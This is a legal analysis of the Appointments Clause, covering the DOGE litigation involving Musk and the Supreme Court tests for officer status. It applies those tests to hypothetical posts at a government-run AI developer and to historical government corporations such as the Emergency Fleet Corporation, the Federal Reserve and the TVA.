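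On February 13, fourteen states sued in Washington. The same day, 26 current and former staff and contractors of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) sued in Maryland. Nonprofit groups soon brought a third case, which the Washington judge, Tanya Chutkan, joined to the states' suit.

The states alleged that Musk ran DOGE, reported only to the President, and directed its staff in at least 17 agencies as they stopped payments, cancelled contracts, put employees on leave and dismantled USAID. They claimed that he was exercising the power of a principal officer without Senate confirmation.

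The government did not argue that anyone had properly appointed Musk. It made four other arguments:

- The Clause depends on the authority a person has in law, not in practice, and no law gave Musk an office or any powers.
- A special government employee's job is temporary by definition, so it cannot be a continuing position.
- Musk only gave advice, as informal advisers have done since Andrew Jackson's presidency.
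- Even if he directed others, the states had not shown that properly appointed officials hadn't approved the actions. In *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), an appeals court had upheld layoffs that unappointed staff planned, because an appointed official took final responsibility.

In *State of New Mexico, et al. v. Elon Musk, et al.* (2025), Judge Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused an emergency order in February because the states had not shown imminent harm. But on May 27 she rejected all four arguments and let the case go ahead.

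She answered the argument that Musk's job was temporary by citing the statute, which defines a special government employee as "an officer or employee". Congress evidently expected some of them to be officers. She then considered the position Musk actually held, whatever his classification. The President could put someone else in charge of DOGE, so the job was not personal to Musk. DOGE had no end date, and the alleged duties were central to the government's work. On the states' account, leading DOGE was therefore a continuing position.

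She called the argument about legal authority circular. Under it, a post the President created without Congress would fall outside the Clause because no statute established it. By that logic, she wrote, he could authorize a "Prime Minister" to veto or amend legislation. She also thought the government had *Andrade* backwards, because an appointed official in that case adopted a plan that staff had prepared, whereas the states alleged that Musk gave orders to appointed officials.

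Chutkan's reasoning is persuasive on whether the post was continuing but incomplete on whether it was established by law. She concluded that the states had alleged a position "established by law" without really explaining which law established it. Later in the same opinion, she let them pursue a separate claim that no law authorized DOGE's conduct, which is awkward to reconcile with that conclusion. Thomas's approach would avoid the difficulty, since it treats the missing law as the violation. Because this was a motion to dismiss, Chutkan had to assume that the states' allegations were true.

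The Maryland case depended more on evidence. On March 18, 2025, Judge Theodore Chuang found that the staff were likely to win. He ordered the government to restore their access to USAID's systems and stop moving to close the agency (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Does 1-26 v. Musk*). An appeals panel suspended his order ten days later. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum wrote, "Unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional" (The Hill, *Appeals court enables Musk to resume cuts at USAID*, 2025). According to Billionaires.Africa (2026), the panel thought that Musk's social media posts did not prove he was issuing orders, and that the evidence fit an adviser better than an officer.

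Much depends on who gave the orders, and the plaintiffs have struggled to find out. In February 2026 Chuang allowed them to question Musk and other former officials under oath. On March 4 the appeals court blocked the questioning by two votes to one, holding that Chuang had wrongly found no other way to get the information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026). Judge Roger Gregory dissented, saying he was "deeply concerned" about the result, given how poorly the government had answered earlier requests for evidence, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

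The states dropped out on December 15, 2025. Musk had left the government that spring, and the Arizona attorney general's office said that DOGE's mission had "essentially collapsed", according to Bloomberg Government's *State Officials End Case Over Elon Musk’s US Government Role* (2025). The Justice Department argued that his departure made the constitutional claims moot, but Chutkan let part of the nonprofits' case proceed on March 23, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Face Claims of Musk Power Overreach as Trump Adviser* (2026) reports that she dismissed their broader claims about firings and cancelled grants but let them argue that Musk, or anyone else leading DOGE, was exercising the power of a Senate-confirmed official.

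Neither that case nor the Maryland one seems to have produced a final ruling by early December 2026. In May, the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question whether the Clause applies to someone who exercises an officer's powers without holding a post created by statute.

### Three posts at an AI company

**A chief executive whose post exists only in the bylaws.** Suppose Congress charters an AI developer and says only that the board may hire whatever officers and employees it needs. The board then creates the post of chief executive in the company's bylaws. The post is clearly continuing, since the next chief executive would take over the same duties, so the remaining question is whether a post created by bylaws is "established by law".

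A court that accepts regulations under a general hiring power would probably accept these bylaws too. *Maurice* supports that result, because Army regulations that Congress had approved created the agent's post. A stricter court might say that no law established the post. On Thomas's view, the company's chief executive would then have no right to exercise significant federal power. Keeping the post out of the statute is therefore a poor way to avoid the Appointments Clause, and Congress could prevent the dispute by naming the post in the charter.

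If the President took control of a company by executive order and sent in an "adviser" to run it, the adviser's job would raise the same questions as Musk's and would be even less likely to have a basis in statute.

Suppose the company hires an outside biologist for six weeks to test whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. She writes her report and leaves. She is not an officer, because her job is short and one-off, very much like the merchant's in *Auffmordt*. She would probably not be one even if her contract made her finding final, as the merchant's valuation could be.

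Hiring her again for the next model would not necessarily change this. The surgeon in *Germaine* could examine one pensioner after another, but only when the Commissioner called on him. The company would create a continuing position, however, if it gave one person a standing duty to test every model and a successor would inherit that duty, even if it still called that person a consultant.

A seat on a release board is continuing under Marshall's reasoning in *Maurice* even if it passes to a different scientist every two years, because the duties pass from each scientist to the next. The seat is still continuing if the board meets only when a model is ready and no holder works full time. As OLC pointed out in 2007, a federal judge with a quiet docket still holds a permanent position.

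The company could instead keep a list of fifty scientists and pick three for each launch. In 1900 the Attorney General advised that the President could name people to a similar list for international arbitration, for six years, without creating offices, partly because they "may never actually exercise any functions at all". Members of the company's list could make the same argument, and *Auffmordt* would support it.

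The argument is weaker than it looks because a frontier developer releases models often, while international disputes might never reach the arbitrators. If panels from the list decided every launch, and the company kept choosing the same few people, a court could reasonably conclude that the company had in effect created a standing board.

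## How much authority makes someone an officer

A release board that reviews every launch is a continuing body, but its members are still employees unless they have enough federal power, which the Supreme Court calls "significant authority". The Court has never defined the phrase. It compares each new post with posts it has already classified, so most of what lawyers know about the threshold comes from a handful of cases about election regulators, judges, Prohibition agents and doctors.

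### The powers of the Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission administers the campaign finance laws. Under the statute at issue in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the President picked two of its six voting members, subject to approval by both houses of Congress, and congressional leaders picked the other four. The Appointments Clause allows neither method, so these commissioners could not use any power reserved for officers.

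The U.S. Supreme Court sorted the commission's powers as follows:

| Power | Who may exercise it |
|---|---|
| Receiving campaign reports, publishing them and investigating | People who are not officers |
| Making rules | Officers only |
| Issuing advisory opinions | Officers only |
| Deciding who is eligible for public funds, or even for federal elective office | Officers only |
| Suing to enforce the law | Officers only |

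The commission could decide for itself whether to sue. The Court called a lawsuit the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law, and the Constitution makes the President responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out. The Court also described the commission's rulemaking, advisory opinions and eligibility decisions as significant governmental duties, and noted that the commission performed them without day-to-day supervision.

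The advisory opinions belong on that list because they gave private parties a legal defense, as the Justice Department pointed out in 2007. If the chief safety officer of a government-run AI company could issue opinions that shielded outside developers from penalties, calling them "guidance" would not turn that power into one an employee could hold.

The ruling on gathering information is narrow. The Court let the commissioners keep that work because a congressional committee could have done it, and Congress can choose its own staff. It did not consider whether an investigator in the executive branch could ever be an officer. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) reads *Buckley* more broadly, as holding that investigative and informative powers are not significant authority. Under either reading, an evaluator who tests the company's own models and writes reports is an employee. The two readings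 could give different answers for an evaluator with legal power to make a rival developer hand over its model weights.

*Buckley* also hints that the threshold is low. The Court reasoned that a first-class postmaster and the clerk of a district court are inferior officers, so the commissioners surely were as well. Few people would call a postmaster's authority "significant" unprompted. The head of model training at a frontier developer has far more influence on the world than any postmaster, but to treat that person as an officer, a court would have to find authority under federal law, not just influence.

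### Judges without the last word

The taxpayers in *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case, disputed about $1.5 billion in alleged tax deficiencies. A special trial judge of the Tax Court held a 14-week trial and drafted an opinion against them, which the Tax Court's chief judge adopted. Special trial judges could only propose decisions in cases that large. The government argued that someone who cannot enter a final decision is an employee rather than an officer.

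The Court disagreed. It listed four things that special trial judges do and said that they use significant discretion in doing them. In *Lucia*, the U.S. Supreme Court took the same list and checked the judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against it:

| Power listed in *Freytag* | What the SEC judges could do |
|---|---|
| Take testimony | Receive evidence, examine witnesses and take depositions before the hearing |
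| Conduct trials | Administer oaths, rule on motions and control how the parties and their lawyers behave |
| Rule on the admissibility of evidence | Decide what goes into the record and issue subpoenas for documents |
| Enforce compliance with discovery orders | Exclude a party or lawyer from the case, or suspend a lawyer from representing the client |

The lawyer the Court had invited to defend the SEC's position objected that the SEC's judges, unlike the tax judges, could not fine or jail people for contempt. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, thought the SEC judges' lesser sanctions were strong enough.

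She also thought the SEC's judges had a stronger claim to be officers than special trial judges did. A special trial judge's draft in a major case had no effect unless a regular judge adopted it, but an SEC judge's decision could become final if the SEC chose not to review it. Even when the SEC did review a case, it accepted its judges' findings about which witnesses to believe unless overwhelming evidence contradicted those findings.

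*Freytag* rests on two grounds, and people still argue over which one matters. The first is that the four powers and the discretion were enough to make special trial judges officers. The second, a fallback, is that these judges could decide smaller cases on their own, the government had conceded that they were officers when they did, and it made no sense for someone to be an officer on some days and an employee on others. The syllabus, the summary printed with the opinion, mentions only the fallback. Kagan's opinion settled the point for now by treating the first ground as primary.

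The parties in *Lucia* asked for a definition of "officer". The government proposed that an officer has power to bind the government or third parties "on significant matters", or performs important and distinctively sovereign functions. The invited lawyer proposed that an officer must bind people in her own name rather than a superior's. Kagan adopted neither definition, because the two sets of judges were nearly identical and that comparison decided the case. She also did not say whether someone who runs hearings needs all four powers to be an officer.

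If a special trial judge is an officer even though the judge's draft opinion has no force, why isn't every influential adviser at a company an officer too? The most plausible answer is that these judges had power over the people in front of them, such as the power to demand documents or exclude a lawyer, long before anyone reviewed the result. The Court has not given this explanation, but it fits both cases.

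Suppose the AI company lets outside developers appeal when it cuts off their access to a model. A permanent hearing examiner who can order developers to produce records and can bar a disruptive lawyer is likely an officer, even if the chief executive signs every ruling. A staff scientist who reads the file and drafts a memo for the chief executive is probably not an officer.

### Assistants and clerks

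During Prohibition, a court convicted John F. Steele of possessing liquor that federal agents had seized from a building in New York. The statute provided for issuing search warrants to "a civil officer of the United States", but this warrant had gone to a Prohibition agent. Steele argued that the agent was only an employee because the Commissioner of Internal Revenue had appointed him, and the Clause does not list the Commissioner among those who may appoint officers.

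In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steele v. United States No. 2* (1925), Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress had used "officer" loosely. He said deputy US marshals, for example, are not officers in the constitutional sense, even though they serve court orders, deal with people's property and rights, and exercise "great responsibility and discretion".

The remark is not a strong precedent because Steele had already lost the chance to raise the issue, the case depended on the meaning of a statute, and Taft did not explain what made a deputy marshal different from an officer.

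The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) explained in 2025 that the law gives the power to a superior official, and the deputy acts as that official's agent. OLC found the same idea in an 1871 Attorney General's opinion, which suggested that early Congresses saw some subordinates as representatives of the officers who appointed them. OLC applies this reasoning to today's federal law enforcement agents and to the ordinary government lawyers who help their superiors conduct lawsuits, because these employees have limited discretion and use powers that belong to someone else.

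*Steele* therefore weighs against reading *Freytag* too broadly. Deputy marshals had plenty of discretion, so discretion alone can't be enough to make someone an officer. It seems to matter whose power the person is using.

A researcher who pauses a training run under the chief safety officer's standing instructions looks like a deputy. If the company's charter gave that power directly to the researcher, the researcher would look less like one. But Congress could not turn everyone below the board into a deputy by formally giving all the company's powers to the board. The SEC's judges worked under a statute that treated their actions as the SEC's own, and the Supreme Court still held that they were officers.

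The history is also inconsistent. Taft grouped deputy customs collectors with deputy marshals as people with similar responsibilities, but OLC's 2007 survey listed deputy collectors among the officials whom early lawyers generally accepted as officers.

Some work is too far from governing to make anyone who does it an officer. In 1990 OLC gave building security, mail operations and building maintenance as examples of work that non-officers can do. These jobs do not affect the legal rights of outsiders and involve no significant policymaking. Much of an AI company's staff would fall into this category, including the people who keep its data centers running.

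OLC called these jobs "ministerial", which can mislead because lawyers also use that word for officials who have duties but little choice about how to perform them, and such officials can be officers. The Justice Department's 2007 survey lists court clerks, customs inspectors and the registers of land offices as examples, and explains that the first Congresses gave most officers very little discretion because they thought discretion threatened liberty. A mailroom worker is an employee because sorting mail uses no governmental power, and would still be an employee if allowed to choose how to sort it.

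### Advisers and suppliers

A position that only gives advice is the clearest example of one that is not an office. In 1899 the House Judiciary Committee considered members of Congress who also sat on commissions that investigated a subject and reported back. It concluded that these seats were not offices, because the commissioners could not decide any question, bind the government or affect anyone's rights. In 1918 an Attorney General distinguished officers, who perform a function of government, from employees, who only help another person perform it.

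An adviser can be very powerful without becoming an officer. In 2002, OLC took the view that the President may give advisers a large role in developing policy and coordinating it between agencies, and may even set out that role in an executive order, as long as they receive no legal power over an agency. The government later described Elon Musk's job in similar terms. By the same reasoning, a White House "AI adviser" would not be an officer even if the managers of a nationalized company had good reason to please the adviser, provided that they were legally free to ignore the advice.

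Suppliers are usually outside the Clause for a similar reason. In 1806 Representative John Randolph proposed a resolution declaring that government contractors were officers and so could not sit in Congress. The House overwhelmingly rejected it, and one member pointed out that it would cover a man who sold the House paper and quills. According to OLC, a contractor normally provides goods or services and receives no governmental power. A contract that does delegate such power on a continuing basis is not exempt, so a company would not necessarily avoid the Clause by outsourcing its release decisions.

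### When advice becomes binding

The members of the Preventive Services Task Force became officers when the Affordable Care Act made some of their advice binding on insurers. The panel's 16 unpaid experts serve four-year terms. They review the evidence on services such as cancer screenings and vote on a grade for each. An A or B means the service probably does more good than harm. More than 40 services have one of these grades, and most insurers must cover them at no charge to the patient. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that members "were not officers at all" before the Affordable Care Act but are now.

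Nobody disputed this in the Supreme Court, which makes the statement weaker as a precedent. According to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025), government lawyers had argued in the trial court that the members were employees because the statute, rather than the panel, made the grades binding. They compared the statute to a regulation that adopts a private organization's technical standard. They dropped the argument on appeal, so the Supreme Court never had to address it.

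The comparison fits the Task Force poorly. It works well for a standard that already exists when lawmakers adopt it, but insurers must follow the Task Force's current grades, and each new vote can change what they have to pay for.

The same difference could matter for AI evaluators. If Congress wrote an existing test for dangerous biological knowledge into law, the people who designed the test would gain no power over anyone. But if Congress barred federal agencies from using any model that the company's evaluators rated "high risk", each new rating would bind those agencies. Evaluators in continuing posts would then have a problem much like the Task Force's.

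The Secretary of Health and Human Services has at least a year to block a recommendation before insurers must follow it, but the members remained officers rather than employees despite that supervision.

It may also be possible to set up a panel that only advises. The Court mentioned a committee on immunization but did not rule on whether its members are officers. They have a decent argument that they only advise, because their recommendations do not take effect until the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them.

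A release board resembles the Task Force if its rejection of an AI model stands unless the chief executive overrules it, and the immunization committee if its vote has no effect until the chief executive adopts it. The second design is safer for a company that wants to hire board members as employees. *Freytag* is still a reason for caution, particularly if the board can also compel people to testify or produce documents.

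### Binding power or important duties

The executive branch has described the threshold in two ways, and they do not fit together as neatly as its lawyers now maintain.

In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel treated "significant authority" as shorthand for the older idea that an officer holds a delegated share of the government's sovereign power. It defined that share as lawful power to bind third parties, or the government itself, for the public benefit. Its examples included arresting suspects, issuing regulations, granting licenses, commanding troops and negotiating with foreign governments. They also included authority over public contracts and public money, which would matter a great deal at a government-run company.

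Under that wording, a small amount of power can be enough. OLC, quoting old legal dictionaries, said that a public officer whose authority is narrow is still an officer. It added that an officer needs no discretion and that review by a superior does not change his status. For example, a taxpayer could appeal an early revenue officer's classification decision twice, the second time to the Treasury Secretary, but the decision bound the taxpayer until someone changed it.

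In 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) emphasized the nature and importance of the duties. It relied on *Lucia* and on a 1908 opinion in which the Attorney General distinguished officers by the "greater importance, dignity, and independence" of their positions. OLC conceded that its 2007 wording could suggest otherwise, but said that "delegated sovereign authority" had always been meant to describe important positions. It said it had never required a constitutional appointment for everyone who uses a little of the government's power.

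This is a believable account of what the executive branch has done, but a strained reading of the 2007 opinion. That opinion listed the power to arrest criminals as sovereign authority, yet under the 2025 opinion, ordinary federal agents, who make arrests, are employees.

The two versions would differ mainly over lower-level positions at an AI company. They would rarely differ at the top, since a chief executive who can bind the whole company on major matters of federal policy passes both.

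A worker on the access desk might enforce a federal rule about who may use the company's most capable models, suspending the accounts of outside users who break it. Taken literally, the 2007 wording suggests that this worker is an officer if the rule gives the power to the post itself, because a suspension binds someone outside the government. A head of department or another authorized official would then have to appoint everyone on the desk who holds such a post, which could mean several hundred appointments. Under the 2025 reading, the worker is almost certainly an employee, because the decision is routine and the rule leaves little room for judgment.

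Under the 2025 reading, an important job is not enough to make someone an officer. Training a model may be the developer's most consequential work, but OLC still requires the person doing it to have authority "pursuant to the laws of the United States". Importance helps only to distinguish among people who already have federal authority.

### Anyone with a statutory duty

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch in *Lucia*, argued that any ongoing statutory duty is enough to make someone an officer, which would remove the word "significant" from the test.

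Thomas took this largely from a 2018 study by the legal scholar Jennifer Mascott, *Who Are "Officers of the United States"?*. According to Thomas, Mascott looked at how people of the founding era used the word "officer" and similar terms, and found that an officer was ordinarily understood to be a person who performed a continuous public duty. The phrase "of the United States" meant "federal". She then checked whether the way the first Congress filled posts matched this usage.

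Thomas found the match convincing. People of the time applied the word "officer" to recordkeepers, clerks and "tidewaiters", who watched goods come ashore at a customhouse. He also cited a congressman who said in 1799 that the word comes from the Latin *officium* and covers everyone whose post requires a public duty. Congress generally had officials with ongoing statutory duties appointed in the ways the Clause allows. Thomas thought other legal principles of the period explained the few exceptions, which included deputies and military officers.

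Thomas's view has more support than its two votes suggest. In a 2007 survey that addressed a somewhat different question, OLC also found many early officers with humble jobs and little discretion. Even in *Buckley*, the Court said that the drafters of the Constitution took the term "officer" to cover all appointed officials "exercising responsibility under the public laws of the Nation", which sounds closer to Thomas's view than to a demanding threshold.

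The Office of Legal Counsel declined to adopt Thomas's definition for two reasons. It would make the importance of a person's duties irrelevant, contrary to the long-standing position of both the Supreme Court and the executive branch. It could also require the government to change how it hires a large part of its workforce. The Court has indicated that well over 90 percent of the people who work for the federal government are not officers, but under Thomas's definition the share could be much lower.

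Those arguments from precedent and practicality do not show that Mascott is wrong about the eighteenth century. The exceptions are a better historical objection. If early Congresses left out even deputies with statutory duties, people at the time may not have regarded every continuing duty as an office. Thomas's answer depends on how well the background principles explain those cases. His theory also seems hard to reconcile with *Steele*, unless the rule for deputies survives as an exception.

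On this view, a charter clause requiring "a registrar" to record every large training run would probably make the registrar an officer, even though the job is clerical. Giving all the statutory duties to the board might not avoid this. Thomas counted the SEC's judges as officers partly because they carried out duties that the statute gave to their agency.

### Letting Congress decide

Justice Stephen Breyer would have decided *Lucia* on statutory grounds. He thought the Administrative Procedure Act required the SEC itself, rather than its staff, to appoint its judges, so the Court did not need to decide whether they were officers.

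If the constitutional question did arise, he would have given substantial weight to what Congress intended. Evidence of that intent would include how much authority Congress gave the post, whether it chose a method of appointment that the Clause allows for officers, and whether it gave the holder protection from dismissal that would be unconstitutional for an officer. He based this approach on the words "by Law", which appear twice in the Clause. Congress would not have complete freedom, and he accepted that it had gone too far in the statute at issue in *Buckley*.

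No other justice joined that part of Breyer's opinion. His rule would be convenient for an AI company, since Congress could indicate which posts in the charter it regarded as offices. Its obvious weakness is that it would give Congress a good deal of influence over when the Clause applies, even though the Clause exists partly to restrain Congress. Breyer also worried that if the majority's approach turned more federal workers into officers, and the Court then extended its limits on job protection to them, the merit-based civil service might slowly break down.

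### Only people who make final decisions

Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the existing cases gave Congress and the agencies too little guidance. In her *Lucia* dissent, which Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined, she proposed that a person has significant authority only if they can make final, binding decisions on the government's behalf. People who only investigate, advise or recommend would be employees.

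Sotomayor drew on the 1899 House report and on an 1822 opinion in which Maine's highest court said that an officer holds a share of sovereign power that "will bind the rights of others". OLC had used the same Maine opinion in 2007 to support the view that a decision can bind people even if a superior may later revise it, but Sotomayor would also have required the decision to be final.

In her view, the SEC's judges were employees. The SEC could consider a case afresh, hear new evidence and replace the judge's findings with its own. In recent years it had granted every party's request for review. Even without a review, a decision became final only when the SEC issued an order saying so. She reconciled this with *Freytag* by relying on its fallback ground, that the tax judges could at least decide small cases.

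Kagan answered that the main part of *Freytag* had rejected exactly this theory. The theory also has a practical problem, because a final signature is easy to arrange and a busy superior may sign almost anything. If an AI company's chief executive approved every one of the release board's votes within minutes, the board would in effect decide which models people could use, yet under Sotomayor's test its members could still be employees. Her rule would give the company clear answers, but also an easy way to keep powerful people outside the Clause.

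The three approaches would classify some possible posts at the company differently. The table assumes that each post is federal and continuing, and that a statute sets out its duties except where noted.

| Post | Current cases | Thomas | Sotomayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing examiner who can demand evidence but only proposes rulings | Officer | Officer | Employee |
| Registrar who records every large training run | Probably an employee | Officer | Employee |
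| Panel member whose votes directly bind outside developers | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| Scientist who advises the chief executive and has no statutory duty | Employee | Employee | Employee |

If an agency is unsure whether a post is an office, it can have an official with the power to appoint officers fill it, so that the appointment is valid either way. The SEC tried something similar in November 2017, when it ratified the appointments of its judges while Lucia's case was still in the courts. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the ratification was valid, but it required Lucia's new hearing to be held before a different judge or the SEC itself.

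## Whether running a business is an exercise of governmental power

The officers in the leading cases wrote rules, enforced them or presided over disputes. A frontier AI developer does little of that. It buys chips and electricity, hires researchers, trains models and sells access to them, and a private company can do all of this without any grant of federal power. If the managers of a government-run developer do the same things, it is unclear whether they exercise authority "pursuant to the laws of the United States". Older cases about government businesses support either answer.

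### Why it might be ordinary business

The best argument for treating the AI developer's work as private is that the people who deal with it consent to do so. English law dictionaries of the founding era said that a man holds an office if he deals with another's affairs "against his will, and without his leave". In 2007 the Justice Department traced that rule to *King v. Burnell* (1700), a case about a censor of the College of Physicians. A supplier who sells chips to the developer and a customer who pays for access to a model have both agreed to the deal, while a taxpayer has not agreed to deal with a revenue officer.

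Some old authorities also distinguish managing public property from governing. In 1822 Maine's highest court advised that an agent who protected timber on public land held no office, because he only looked after the land under the governor's regulations. The judges thought his duties were much like those of a state printer or a contractor who builds a prison. In *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), the US Supreme Court described the power to vote government-owned shares as "not sovereign but proprietary in its nature". By the same reasoning, a government-owned model is property, and selling access to it is closer to managing timber than to regulating anyone.

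*Springer* supports this side less than the quotation suggests. The Court held that the Philippine legislature could not choose the people who would vote the government's shares in a company, whether or not those people were public officers in the strict sense. So even if running an AI company is "proprietary" work, Congress might not be able to fill the jobs itself.

The argument from corporate law is that directors of a government-run company approve budgets and pick a chief executive, as directors everywhere do. If the charter gives the company only the usual powers of a corporation, Congress has given its directors no power that private directors lack. But private directors ultimately answer to shareholders who put up their own money. The directors of a wholly government-owned company manage the public's money, and a federal law created their seats.

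### The Emergency Fleet Corporation

The United States ran a large business in an emergency during the First World War. On April 16, 1917, ten days after the country entered the war, the US Shipping Board set up the Emergency Fleet Corporation under the ordinary company law of the District of Columbia to buy, build and operate merchant ships. The statute allowed private shareholders, but the government took all $50 million of the stock.

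In February 1919 Strang, one of the corporation's inspectors, signed three orders for the Duval Ship Outfitting Company, in which he was a partner, to repair and alter the steamship *Lone Star*. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that barred people from acting as agents of the United States in dealings with their own firms. They argued that the corporation was an arm of the government, so its acts were the acts of the United States.

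In *United States v. Strang* (1921), Justice James McReynolds disagreed. He wrote that the corporation was "a separate entity" even though the United States owned all its stock. The corporation hired its own inspectors, only it could remove them, and they could sign contracts only on its behalf. He wrote that this was apparently one reason Congress had authorized a corporation.

*Strang* interpreted a criminal statute, not the Appointments Clause, and its reasoning transfers badly. McReynolds counted it in Strang's favor that neither the President nor any officer designated by Congress had appointed the inspectors. In an Appointments Clause case, relying on that fact would be circular, because the lack of a proper appointment is what the challenger complains about.

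A year later, the corporation's separation from the government left it open to lawsuits. Three shipbuilding companies alleged that it had stopped paying them, unlawfully taken over their property and forced one of them into a new contract. In *Sloan Shipyards Corporation v. United States Shipping Board Emergency Fleet Corporation* (1922), the Supreme Court let them sue it as they would any other company. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that the corporation might be an instrument of government "for the greatest ends", but thought an agent must still answer for its own acts.

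Chief Justice William Howard Taft's dissent drew a distinction that may be more useful for AI than the majority's reasoning. The corporation had started with the powers of an ordinary company, but Taft argued that the power to do what it did to the shipbuilders belonged by statute to the President, who could delegate it. The delegated powers, as the Supreme Court described them in *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924), included requisitioning shipbuilding contracts, unfinished ships and entire shipyards, and compliance was compulsory. An AI executive who could commandeer a chip factory in this way would almost certainly be exercising governmental power, even if buying chips on the open market is ordinary business.

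In *United States Shipping Board Merchant Fleet Corporation v. Harwood* (1930), Justice Harlan Stone described the corporation as a government agency "with its every action government controlled", yet held it to contracts that it had signed in its own name. Lawyers for a government-run AI company could use this to argue that its managers bind only the company, not the United States. That argument is decent on who pays a debt but weaker on the constitutional question, because a company that meets the *Lebron* test is itself part of the government, so managers who bind the company bind part of the government.

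### Why it might be governmental power

In *Maurice*, Chief Justice John Marshall thought an agent of fortifications was an officer. The agent was mostly a buyer, with the duties of "a purchasing quartermaster, commissary, and paymaster". Marshall called these duties important, and reasoned that if the President did not get forts built directly through a series of contracts, officers would have to do that work for him. The finance and procurement chief of a government-run AI developer looks a lot like this agent, with data centers in place of forts.

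Other early authorities agree that spending public money can be part of governing. Alexander Hamilton included the "application and disbursement of the public moneys" in the administration of government. Justice Joseph Story's 1833 treatise counted people with authority over the nation's supplies among its most important civil officers. In 1858 Mississippi's highest court held that a levee commissioner was an officer because he made contracts for building levees, sued to enforce them and handled large sums of public money. He could also in effect levy taxes, which makes him a weaker comparison for anyone at an AI company.

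The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) relied on these sources in 2007 when it counted authority over public contracts and public money as sovereign power.

The courts have not settled whether running a business is an exercise of governmental power. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service called it "unsettled" whether making grants or signing contracts for the government is significant authority. It noted that a contract can bind the government and give it rights to enforce against the other party, and that awarding grants may involve policy choices that Congress left to the head of an agency. But states and private bodies often decide how to spend federal funds, or who gets a share, without being federal officers.

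That last point is little help to a government-run company, because its managers are inside the federal government, while a state or charity that receives a federal grant is outside it. In 2003, President George W. Bush relied on this difference to avoid an Appointments Clause problem with a federally funded fellowship that a private corporation was going to run. He told the department head to treat the money as a grant to the corporation. Calling a government-run company's budget a "grant" would probably not avoid that problem if the company were itself part of the government.

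The case for governmental power is therefore stronger than it first looks, but it would cover too many people if every contract counted. A federal office manager who orders printer paper also spends public money and binds the government. The word "significant" has to exclude such people, and it would under OLC's 2025 emphasis on the importance of a person's duties. That emphasis does not settle how large or how political a purchase must be to make the person who approves it an officer.

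### Trading securities at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee steers US interest rates mainly by ordering trades in government securities. To lower rates, it tells the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to buy them, which puts more cash into the banks. Selling has the opposite effect. Private investors trade the same securities every day, so the committee is a good test of whether a commercial act can be an exercise of federal power.

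Seven of the Federal Open Market Committee's twelve members are Federal Reserve governors, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The other five come from the regional Reserve Banks, which commercial banks own, and are normally Reserve Bank presidents. In *Melcher v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1986), a district court held that these five were not officers because they were "otherwise private individuals". An appeals court upheld the result on other grounds.

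The Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members* (2019) rejected that view and concluded that the five are inferior officers. It found that they exercise significant authority because the committee sets national monetary policy by ordering trades on the government's behalf and issues regulations that bind the Reserve Banks. Although the five were a minority, OLC reasoned that every voting member of a body shares in its power, since otherwise no single member of any board would be an officer.

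OLC described rulemaking as "another form" of sovereign authority, so it apparently thought ordering the trades was significant authority too. That view undercuts the claim that buying and selling can never be governmental. But the trades mattered because they set policy for the whole economy, and OLC did not suggest that the staff in New York who carry them out are officers. It also expressly left open whether a Reserve Bank president's other duties would make that person an officer. Those duties include running a bank that lends to other banks and processes their payments, which is much closer to running an ordinary business.

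Buying chips to train the next model looks more like running a Reserve Bank than like serving on the committee that sets interest rates. The comparison with the committee is stronger if the AI company uses its purchases or prices as a tool of national policy. If its board paid double for American chips to keep a domestic factory open, or priced a model to slow its spread abroad, it would be making economic or foreign policy through transactions that are still commercial in form.

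The courts may also give the Federal Reserve special treatment that a new AI company could not count on. *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution* (2024), a law review article, predicts that even the current Supreme Court is unlikely to strike down the committee's power over monetary policy, though it acknowledges that this prediction is, at least on first inspection, "discordant" with some of what the Court has already said about appointments and removals.

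### Selling electricity at the Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is probably the closest existing match for a large government-run technology company. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court noted that the TVA ran about 60 power plants, served more than nine million people in seven states and brought in over $10 billion a year, enough to operate without federal appropriations.

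The President nominates its nine part-time directors and the Senate confirms them. This is how principal officers get their posts, so the directors would be validly appointed whatever their constitutional status. The board chooses the chief executive.

In the best-known ruling about TVA directors, *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1940), a federal appeals court upheld the President's power to dismiss one. In 1938 the chairman, Arthur Morgan, accused his fellow directors of misconduct but would give details only to a committee of Congress. President Franklin Roosevelt treated this as a quarrel among members of the executive branch, held three hearings and removed him. Morgan sued for his salary and lost. The court called the TVA "predominantly an administrative arm of the executive department" and thought it quite unlike regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.

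About forty years later, the TVA had a dispute with the Secretary of Energy, and the Justice Department relied on *Morgan* to conclude that the Attorney General should resolve it. The Department reasoned that the TVA's directors "carry out executive functions" under the President's direction, which suggests that running a power company can be executive work. But neither *Morgan* nor the Department's opinion addressed whether the directors have enough authority to be officers under the Appointments Clause. The method Congress chose for appointing them doesn't prove that they are officers either. In 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel declined to say whether a constitutional method of appointment by itself makes someone an officer.

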